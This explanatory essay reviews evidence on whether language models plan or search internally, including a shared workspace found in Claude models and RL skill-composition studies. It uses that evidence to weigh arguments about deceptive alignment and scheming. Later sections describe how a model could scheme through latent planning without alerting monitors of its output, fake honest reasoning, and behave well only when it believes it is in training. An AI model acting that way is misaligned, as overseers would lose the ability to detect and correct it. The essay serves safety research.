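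Open-ended tasks are harder to study because they have no single right answer whose causes researchers can trace. The closest test so far is Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with children's stories, in which even the largest model rarely adapted a sentence to a planned word. The claim that larger models develop a single search process has the least support. The chess and graph networks that look ahead each learned one task where looking ahead helps. A language model could become more general on every task and still use many broad mechanisms instead of one.

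Uncertainty compounds across the four steps of this argument. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all four hold would be 24 per cent. The probability that large models search could be higher, because search could also arise in other ways, such as through a different kind of training.

### The case for a continued patchwork

A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, argues that very capable systems may need only heuristics. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network learns from its training data, such as a lookup or a logical rule. One example is a rule that raises the activation for "dog" when the network detects both a dog's ears and its snout.

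The post claims that a patchwork of heuristics is a useful model of everything a neural network computes, and that networks generalize by combining their heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. It also claims, with less confidence, that learning many heuristics and ways to combine them is enough for human-level AI and beyond. If scaling adds heuristics and combinations, and also makes models more powerful, nobody can currently say what the limit of heuristics is. The number of possible combinations grows fast, since a thousand heuristics can form about half a million pairs.

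According to the post, language models may search or plan, but heuristics would probably carry out the search. One forward pass might use between a thousand and a million heuristics, though this range is a guess. The post also suggests that training a model to be an assistant mostly changes how existing heuristics combine, which might be much easier than learning new ones. It quotes a related prediction by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expected heuristics to become more and more general as systems grow more powerful, without ever separating neatly into an objective, a model of the world and a search process.

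On this view, a model's abilities should stay uneven, because they depend on which heuristics it has and which ones it has learned to combine. But the author concedes a serious objection: a large enough bag of heuristics can describe any computation, so the hypothesis is compatible with every prediction about future systems. The author replies that explanations based on heuristics should be understandable to people, and that researchers can test whether they are.

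The post's loose definition causes a similar problem. Column addition also consists of simple functions, so it counts as a combination of heuristics. Finding that a model consists of simple parts therefore does little to show whether it runs an algorithm. According to the post, researchers also find simple heuristics more easily than complex structures, so the evidence for heuristics probably looks stronger than it is.

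### A shared workspace in Claude

The best evidence for a more general mechanism comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which studied Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The paper borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means a small store of information that many specialised brain processes can access.

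To find something similar in Claude, they looked for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer they computed

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the vector at one position in that layer and h_final is the vector after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h affects h_final. The researchers averaged it over positions in a thousand texts, so that J reflects what an activation usually leads to rather than its role in one sentence. Combined with the model's final step, which turns vectors into token scores, J gives one direction for each token. At any moment only about 25 of these directions are clearly active, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

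This small part of the activations has a large effect on reasoning. When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, the swap produced the expected answer in 54 per cent of trials in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap worked in earlier layers than a direct swap of the answers did, which is evidence that the model had not yet computed the answer in those layers.

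They then tested whether the model uses the same direction for different tasks. They made the same swap, from "France" to "China", in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and numbers, using four questions for each category. The swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace or represent them in a way the method misses.

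The MLPs in the middle layers also amplified these directions about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small set of attention heads specialised in copying them between positions.

### Does a shared space mean a shared procedure?

The workspace is a strong case of reuse, but representing "France" in one shared place doesn't give the model a single method for answering questions about France. The model still has to store that the capital is Paris and that the continent is Europe, and it could retrieve each fact with a separate lookup. The swap shows that these lookups take their input from the same direction, but not that they work the same way internally.

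A shared format makes it easier to chain lookups, since one can use the result of another. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in successively later layers. This is a sequence of steps within one forward pass, which is more than a sum of independent rules. It isn't search, because the model had no options to compare. In another prompt, the model had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and the workspace held mainly the strategy it went on to follow. This shows which option the model selected, but not how it did so.

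Rhyming comes closer to planning. After "The soldier marched into the night", the direction for "fight" was active at the start of the second line, and Sonnet 4.5 ended the line with "the coming fight". Swapping the "fight" direction for the "light" direction changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word also shaped the word before it. This extends the finding of rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku to a later model, but the example involves only one planned word and no comparison of alternatives.

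Many tasks don't use the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model therefore uses information about the language in at least two ways, and only one of them depends on the workspace.

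The researchers also suppressed the ten most active workspace directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Some open-ended tasks therefore depend on the same workspace as short puzzles, which gives some support for generalising from narrow tasks to open-ended ones. But suppression can worsen performance on a task without showing what procedure the model normally uses for it.

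The workspace also seems too small for a wide search. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six at a time. The model could represent two concepts at once, but had difficulty solving a multi-step sum while also representing another concept. To compare dozens of unrelated plans in one forward pass, the model would need to store them elsewhere or represent them much more compactly.

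### How training can weaken or strengthen planning

The couplet about the rabbit illustrates why Hanna and Ameisen think ordinary pre-training weakens the pressure to plan. If the couplet appears in a training text, a model that hasn't planned the rhyme may give a low probability to "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and training penalises it for that. But by the time the model has to predict the rhyme, the human author has already written "like a starving", which gives the model much of the benefit of having planned the rhyme itself.

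Pre-training still creates some pressure to plan, because a model that anticipates "accountant" is better at predicting the "an" before it. But planning improves predictions of only the few words that depend on the plan.

When a model is trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs, no one corrects a line that can't lead to a rhyme, so the whole couplet may earn no reward. Training can therefore favour an early word because of what it makes possible later. This is a reason to expect more planning, but the model doesn't have to plan inside the forward pass to earn the reward. It can also write out a plan or learn stock openings that usually work.

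Nobody has yet compared latent planning in copies of the same pre-trained model trained with and without reinforcement learning. Existing experiments mostly measure whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems they could not solve before.

### New procedures or new combinations

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that current reinforcement learning methods don't produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns. Models trained with these methods did better than their base models when they had one attempt at each problem, but the base models did as well or better when they had many attempts.

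These results are compatible because the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts. With 128 attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving each. If training raises the figure to 90 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, the average for a single attempt jumps from 2 to 45 per cent, but one problem is now out of reach. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports this pattern across several benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts, but the models lost more problems than they gained when they had many.

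*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which training did take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The researchers invented a programming language based on a puzzle game in which players sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. One type of problem asks for a program that accepts any tape containing a certain sequence, such as two greens, a red and two blues. Qwen3-4B solved none of these problems in 128 attempts.

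Rewarding only complete solutions didn't help, because the model never produced one. The researchers first rewarded programs for each test they passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, the model still succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Its success rate then rose suddenly, and it eventually solved all the problems of this type. On easier problems, or with a weaker training setup, reinforcement learning mostly improved skills the model already had.

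Sun and colleagues tested how far new skills transfer, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. A model might train separately on rotating containers and on rotating objects, then be tested on a problem with both. Models did fairly well on such combinations but poorly when a problem required a different kind of solution, for instance when special starting conditions made the motion perfectly regular.

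Other experiments suggest that models build new abilities by combining skills they already have. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models answered questions about invented people by combining facts they had learned in training with facts in the prompt. Models that learned the combined task from worked examples scored 90 per cent on familiar facts and paths of reasoning, but 18 per cent on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed this gap only if the model had first learned to use each source of facts separately.

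*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning produces new abilities by improving the model's performance on sub-tasks it can already solve. This could look like a sudden discovery, even though no step is new. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 60 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.6 per cent of attempts. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem in 60 per cent of attempts.

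The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as new. A sequence of familiar steps can be a new algorithm, just as column addition is more than a table of sums. But these experiments measured answers, not circuits. Sun and colleagues call the sudden jump they found "grokking". Researchers have traced the mechanism behind a similar jump in modular addition, but what changed inside the model in this case is unknown. Dalton cites work by Venhoff and colleagues (2025), who found that base models often already contain many of the mechanisms that reasoning models use. He also knows of no study that has established a conventional algorithm inside a reasoning model. As recently as September 2026, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* described it as unclear whether models can combine learned skills to solve new problems.

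### Search in written reasoning

A model's written working can contain a search, just as it can follow an algorithm that the forward pass lacks. In the number game Countdown, for example, players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 9 and a target of 30, a model might write 9 + 6 = 15 and 15 × 4 = 60, which is too high. It might then write 9 − 4 = 5 and 5 × 6 = 30, and give that as its answer.

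The text as a whole is a search, but to write each line the model needs only a rough sense of which numbers to try next, a small calculation and a comparison with 30. The rejected attempt stays in the text, so the model doesn't have to keep it in its activations.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on Countdown. The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than in training and to build expressions with unseen shapes, which suggests that they reused solutions to smaller parts. But they learned some shapes much later than others. They learned balanced expressions such as (4 + 5) × (9 − 6) before deeper, lopsided ones, and expressions with most of the operations on the right, such as 40 − (2 × (3 + 6)), remained difficult even at the same depth.

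A program that tries every combination would have no trouble with either side. The models' difficulty may come from writing left to right, so in the last example they have to commit to "40 −" before they have worked out the brackets. If so, their written search still depends on how well they look ahead in the forward pass.

The workspace study provides more direct evidence that writing replaces some internal work. Suppressing the workspace in Sonnet 4.5 hurt its performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. This result doesn't show how the model produces each line, which could involve anything from one lookup to several chained steps.

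Success on long tasks is therefore little evidence of how a model works. A system that completes a large programming project may have planned it in a forward pass, but it may also have written a plan, tried different pieces of code and kept whatever passed the tests. Failure is also ambiguous. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5 to simulate several bouncing objects, its success rate fell from about 80 per cent on the basic problems to about 10 per cent on those of medium difficulty. As with long additions, either a patchwork of heuristics or a sound procedure that occasionally makes mistakes could produce this drop.

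A more informative test would be to delete the failed attempt at 60 from a model's Countdown solution, along with the model's stored activations for it, and let the model continue. If the search depends on the written text, the model should often try the same combination again. If it avoids that combination as reliably as before, something in the forward pass must be ruling it out.

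## What the trend implies for deceptive alignment

A model can search without being deceptively aligned. Hubinger and colleagues propose three further conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective has to extend past the next change to its parameters, because otherwise the model has no reason to protect it. The model also has to know that training selects for something, and roughly what. It has to expect the threat of modification to end, so that it can pursue its own objective later. Rules about digits, articles and rhymes fall far short of these conditions, which suggests an argument that deceptive alignment is unlikely.

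### The sceptical argument

1. Deceptive alignment requires a stable objective and reasoning about training.
2. Both of these require general search inside the model.
3. Language models are patchworks of heuristics and have no general search.
4. Greater scale does not change this.
5. Deceptive alignment is therefore unlikely by default, meaning unless developers do something that specifically encourages it.

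Hubinger and colleagues argue that deceptive alignment requires a stable objective and reasoning about training. They also come closest to saying that search is necessary, since by their definition only a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that itself performs search, can be deceptively aligned. But they treat the link between search and coherent objectives as an assumption that needs more study.

Nikankin and colleagues defend the patchwork claim only for arithmetic. The LessWrong post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* applies it to neural networks in general and expects it to remain true as models grow. But the post also allows that heuristics could carry out a search, so its author need not accept the conclusion.

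Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, accept the conclusion. They think an AI learns "contextually-activated heuristics", which people may or may not choose to describe as a goal. They put the probability of this kind of deceptive behaviour emerging spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less.

But Belrose and Pope's case doesn't depend on the absence of search. They imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for many operation plans, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. This program searches for plans that score well on an explicit objective. As it considers more plans, they expect it to find some that exploit the estimate, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.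 In their view, a system can therefore search without pursuing its internal objective in any broad sense.

Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* gives a different reason. Pre-training scores each predicted word separately, so a model gains nothing by doing worse on the current word to do better on a later one. It therefore has little incentive to acquire long-term goals. This reasoning doesn't apply to reinforcement learning on whole answers, and neither does Hanna and Ameisen's similar explanation of why models plan so little.

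### Counting goals and counting sums

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates the probability of deceptive alignment at about 25 per cent. He calls it "scheming", meaning that a model performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. The estimate applies to a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and was trained on varied, long tasks.

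His basic reason is that behaving well in training may help a model gain power. If so, a model with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well, whereas few goals would lead a model to behave well for its own sake.

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would rule out learning to add. In one experiment, a network trained on only 992 of the 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999 generalised to new sums. Nearly all the possible ways to answer the other sums are wrong, so if we went by the number of possibilities, we would expect the network to get the 992 sums right and the rest wrong. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't tell which outcome training will produce by counting the possible ones.

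Critics replied in the discussion of the essay that some possibilities should count more than others. Many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones, so a count weighted this way correctly predicts that networks generalise. It could still favour deception if a model with some arbitrary simple goal is simpler overall than a model with the goal its developers intended. The dispute then depends on which kind of simplicity training favours.

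### Why training might favour a compact optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training could produce a model that searches. One is the variety of situations the model has to handle. Training can tune separate heuristics for a few kinds of situation, but with many kinds it has to divide its effort among them. A model that searches can work out what to do when it meets a new situation. Their simple formula for this is

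total work per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the amount of optimization training performs, measured in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. N is the number of kinds of situation, x is the amount of optimization the model itself does in each one, and f(x) is the amount of optimization training needs to produce a model that can do this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training supplies 1,000 bits, and that learning search takes 600 of them but provides 20 bits for each kind of situation. With 10 kinds, a model that learns only heuristics has 100 bits for each, while a model with search has 60, because it spreads the remaining 400 bits across the 10 kinds and adds 20 to each. With 100 kinds, the model with only heuristics has 10 bits for each and the model with search has 24. Search provides more bits for each kind once there are more than 30 kinds.

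The evidence from language models fits poorly with this model's assumption that every kind of situation needs its own policy, because many heuristics work across situations. In Pythia-2.8B, for instance, attention heads that promote the names of countries can help with questions about any landmark. The effective number of situations may therefore be much smaller than it looks.

The formula also assumes that a model learns to search once and can then do it anywhere. But the Qwen-3 models seem to learn planning separately for articles, verbs and rhymes. If search required another 600 bits for each kind of situation and saved only 20 bits in each, it would never save bits overall, however many kinds there were. In practice, some of those 600 bits are probably shared between situations, since the successful Qwen-3 circuits have a similar structure.

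Hubinger and colleagues' other reason is compression. A list of every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, while a program that solves any maze may be quite short. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it could produce the general program even if the model only sees one maze. This argument depends entirely on a preference for simplicity, which the argument from variety does not need.

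There is some evidence of a preference for simplicity, such as the switch from stored answers to a general mechanism in modular addition. But this preference can also preserve a simple heuristic such as "write *a*", so it favours search only where no simple rule does nearly as well.

Training must also be able to reach the search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may miss an excellent algorithm if half of it is useless without the rest. This seems to have happened with the graph networks that had enough layers for the merging algorithm but often failed to learn it. Hubinger and colleagues also expected greater capacity to make mesa-optimizers more likely, but extra width did not help the graph networks.

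### From an optimizer to a deceptive one

Evan Hubinger, the first author of that paper, later argued in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that gradient descent leads to deceptive models by default. He imagines a model with three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for pursuing objectives, and an objective. Any capable model needs the first two, so he compares models only by the length of their objectives.

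Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 5,000 bits to specify everything the developers want, but only 50 to specify "as many gold coins as possible, for ever". A model with the gold-coin objective can still behave perfectly in training if it works out that good behaviour will let it collect coins later. It doesn't have to store what the developers want in its objective, because it can infer this from its knowledge of the world. As the developers' wishes become more complicated, the deceptive model's advantage in simplicity grows.

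Carlsmith doubts that deceptive models have a large simplicity advantage. Both deceptive and honest models need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so an honest model's objective can refer to concepts it already has. That might take 60 bits instead of 5,000, and the deceptive model would then save only 10. Hubinger had already argued that such a reference is hard to get right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees identifies its mother by a very simple rule, but the rule fails if the first thing it sees is a human.

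Carlsmith and Hubinger agree that deception requires extra reasoning. A deceptive model has to work out repeatedly why it should behave well and whether it can stop. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the gain in simplicity. Hubinger thinks the disadvantage will matter less over time, since larger models have more computation available and can use it to run simpler algorithms. He cites as evidence experiments in which the smallest network that could fit its training data generalised worst.

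Claude's workspace has a small capacity, which is some evidence that the extra reasoning would leave less capacity for the task, at least within a forward pass. A model that kept a hidden objective active there might therefore do worse on its task. It could avoid this by storing the conclusion "behave well" as a habit, but then it would no longer be working out whether good behaviour still served its objective.

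The talk also includes an argument that doesn't depend on simplicity. Early in training, a model learns rough substitutes for what the developers want, such as a preference for gold coins. Gradient descent could perfect these substitutes, but each correction brings only a small improvement. Making the preference for coins long-term would at once give the model a reason to do everything training rewards, so this single change could improve its performance much more. But this works only if the model can already reason from a distant goal to its present behaviour, and the Qwen-3 models mostly plan just one word ahead inside the forward pass.

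### Does deception require a search module?

Arguments about deceptive alignment often treat a model's goal as separate from its ability to pursue goals, so that the goal could be replaced without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope quote Carlsmith, who describes this picture as a "goal-achieving engine" with a "goal slot". They think training is unlikely to produce such a design, because a model that can pursue any possible goal has to keep knowledge that is useless for its actual tasks, which makes it less efficient than a model with specialised mechanisms.

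Search could also exist without a separate module. Some alignment researchers compare a language model to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move and must rely on habits acquired through years of working through trees of possible moves. A forward pass has a similar limit because it cannot run the same layer twice. To repeat one search step ten times, the network would need ten copies of it in successive layers. These researchers therefore expect a mixture of heuristics and partial search steps, with no clear point at which a model becomes an optimizer. Others reply that a large network might have enough spare capacity for the copies.

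The chess network fits the idea of a mixture fairly well. It uses specialised attention heads to look several moves ahead, and researchers haven't found a separate search module in it. A network made of specialised parts can therefore do some of what a search does. This weakens the sceptical argument, because evidence that a model is a patchwork does not by itself show that it can't compare the consequences of its actions.

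A model might also recall a deceptive strategy instead of working it out. Hubinger notes that language models learn many facts about training because they have to predict text about machine learning. Claude can already combine stored facts within a forward pass, as when it gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A few recalled steps could conceivably lead from "training changes models that reveal a different goal" to "do not reveal one", though no study of the eight cases has found such a chain. A model that only followed a stored rule about hiding its behaviour would not be deceptively aligned in the strict sense, but the rule could still do harm.

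A patchwork might also make the strategy less effective. Carlsmith points out that training continues to change a model while it is behaving well. If the model's goals are a "tangled kludge of local heuristics" that also supply its abilities, changes that improve its performance may alter the goals it is behaving well to protect. A goal stored separately from its abilities would be easier to preserve, though Carlsmith notes that it could drift too, because a deceptive model performs equally well whichever long-term goal it has.

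### Deception in some contexts only

If models learn to plan one task at a time, they might also learn to deceive one task at a time. Hubinger considers a version of this in which training rewards a model for using as little computation as possible on each input. On easy inputs, the model would answer correctly without deceptive reasoning, which would waste computation. On inputs that already need long reasoning, deception might be the easiest way to do well. He expects the result to depend heavily on the input, and says his division of models into honest and deceptive is almost certainly too neat.

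The parts of such a mixture could conflict, as they did in the forgotten chess puzzles, where a preference for safe moves overrode the winning sacrifice. In a language model, habits of honest or cautious behaviour could similarly override a deceptive plan, or a habit of secrecy could override honest reasoning. Which prevailed could vary with the situation.

Partial deception would be hard to maintain throughout training. Suppose that a model's own objective conflicts with the training objective in 300 situations, and that its heuristics have a 1 per cent chance of failing to detect the need for good behaviour in each. The chance of at least one failure is about 95 per cent. Carlsmith notes that, before a model understands that it is in training, training also directly penalises the model's objective whenever that objective leads to worse performance.

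But a slip doesn't guarantee that training will remove the deception. Hubinger expects that if developers find an example of deceptive behaviour and train against it, the model will often become more careful about when to defect. If the model relies on a patchwork of heuristics, training might correct the one that failed and leave similar ones in other contexts untouched. This could make deception less general without eliminating it.

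### Written reasoning as the missing search

The sceptical argument is about search inside the model, but a model can also write out an objective, a list of options and a judgement of each in its chain of thought. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a system can more easily run a complex optimization process if it can save and recall information. A model that writes "if I refuse, they will retrain me" can read that sentence in every later forward pass, so heuristics could produce each step of the reasoning, as they can in written arithmetic.

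Hanna and Ameisen cite behavioural evidence that models can reason in this way. Meinke and colleagues (2025) induced scheming in language models and detected it by reading their chains of thought. This result seriously weakens the claim that deception needs general search in the forward pass. It is weaker evidence about what models do by default, because the researchers set out to produce the behaviour.

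If a model has to write text to search for a plan, people can read the plan. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make deception harder by forcing models to reason in a form that humans can follow. Planning in the forward pass, or latent planning, would remove part of this protection. Hanna and Ameisen say it should be studied partly because it could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its output. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and describe the models' planning abilities as "nascent". But because these abilities appear to improve with scale, they recommend monitoring them as models grow.

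Hubinger is sceptical that written reasoning makes models much more transparent. A deceptive model could write whatever makes it look honest, and each forward pass could still contain deceptive reasoning. How serious this is depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In mathematics, Claude's written steps seem to replace some of its internal work, but deciding to leave something out of the text would need far less internal reasoning.

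### What behaviour can reveal

In Hubinger's scenario, honest and deceptive models behave identically throughout training, so comparing their answers during training cannot distinguish them. Different behaviour later would not identify the mechanism either. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right because it had learned a heuristic, not a plan to deceive anyone.

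Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. Belrose and Pope's supporters can take the result as a sign that training usually produces the intended goal once the data distinguish it from the alternatives. One critic replied that the experiment is weak evidence about deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model would also collect the coin during training, wherever it was placed. More varied data can remove a mistaken heuristic, but a model that is already behaving well on purpose has no mistakes to correct.

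Comparisons of deceptive behaviour across model sizes face similar difficulties. If a larger model more often behaves well only when it believes it is in training, it may have a stronger objective of its own. Or it may just understand the description of the training process better, or have been trained differently on when to refuse requests. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary what the model is told about the consequences of training, one consequence at a time, and check whether its behaviour changes as each explanation predicts. For example, they could tell the model that training won't alter its goals.

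Consistent mistakes are weak evidence of a goal. GPT-J's wrong sums were often exactly 10 too low, but this doesn't suggest that it was trying to produce small numbers. A model with a stable goal could also make erratic mistakes if it pursued that goal with unreliable heuristics. If mistakes become more or less consistent as models grow, that would help predict failures, but it would not show whether an algorithm, a search or a patchwork of heuristics produced them.

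### If the patchwork persists, and if it does not

Carlsmith's 25 per cent applies only to models that already pursue goals coherently and understand their situation. The overall probability also depends on the chance that training produces such a model. If that chance were 10 per cent, these models would add 2.5 percentage points to the total. Evidence about heuristics mainly affects this chance, but it may also affect the 25 per cent, since tangled goals are harder to protect. The condition alone can't explain Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1 per cent, because under Carlsmith's estimate the chance of getting such a model would have to be only 0.4 per cent.

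If much larger models still rely on patchworks of heuristics, deceptive alignment in the strict sense becomes less likely. A model would need suitable heuristics in every context where training might expose it, and nothing in training rewards it for developing them as a coherent set. It could still deceive in certain contexts or in its written reasoning. Such deception could be hard to find inside the network because it might consist of thousands of weak contributions, and removing any one of them could have as little effect as removing a single arithmetic rule does in Llama 3 8B. Testing the model in one context would also reveal little about its behavior in others.

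Partial consolidation is closest to what researchers have found so far. Models share concepts and some steps across tasks, but use separate mechanisms for many of them. Such a model could represent its situation in one place and use that representation in many contexts, which would make widespread deception easier to learn. Researchers could also look for that representation, since a concept such as "this is a test" might be as readable in Claude's workspace as "spider" was. But many of Claude's abilities don't depend on the workspace, so finding nothing there would not rule out deception elsewhere.

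Full consolidation would mean that one general procedure evaluates plans for every kind of task. This would remove the main obstacle that the sceptical argument raises, and Carlsmith's estimate would apply more directly. Deceptive alignment would still not necessarily follow, because the model's objective could be the intended one or concern only the current task. Detection would become easier in one respect, because researchers who found the procedure could study what it optimizes for instead of checking thousands of rules.

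In another respect, detecting deception could become harder. The essay *Deep Deceptiveness* argues that a capable AI need not contain any specifically deceptive part. In the essay's account, deception results from general reasoning skills that exploit the fact that misleading people would help the AI achieve its objective. None of those skills would look deceptive in isolation. A researcher could understand each step of the procedure and still have to work out what it would do when honesty and the objective conflict.

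Hubinger therefore thinks that researchers should examine models early in training, before there is a deceptive model that could hide from their tools. For models that have finished training, Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of a broad action, such as a refusal or a piece of advice, because a hidden goal may not depend on any single word. Few researchers have tried this. Hanna and Ameisen's own method also needs transcoders, which are scarce for large open models, so it is currently harder to look for planning in larger models, where researchers most expect to find it.
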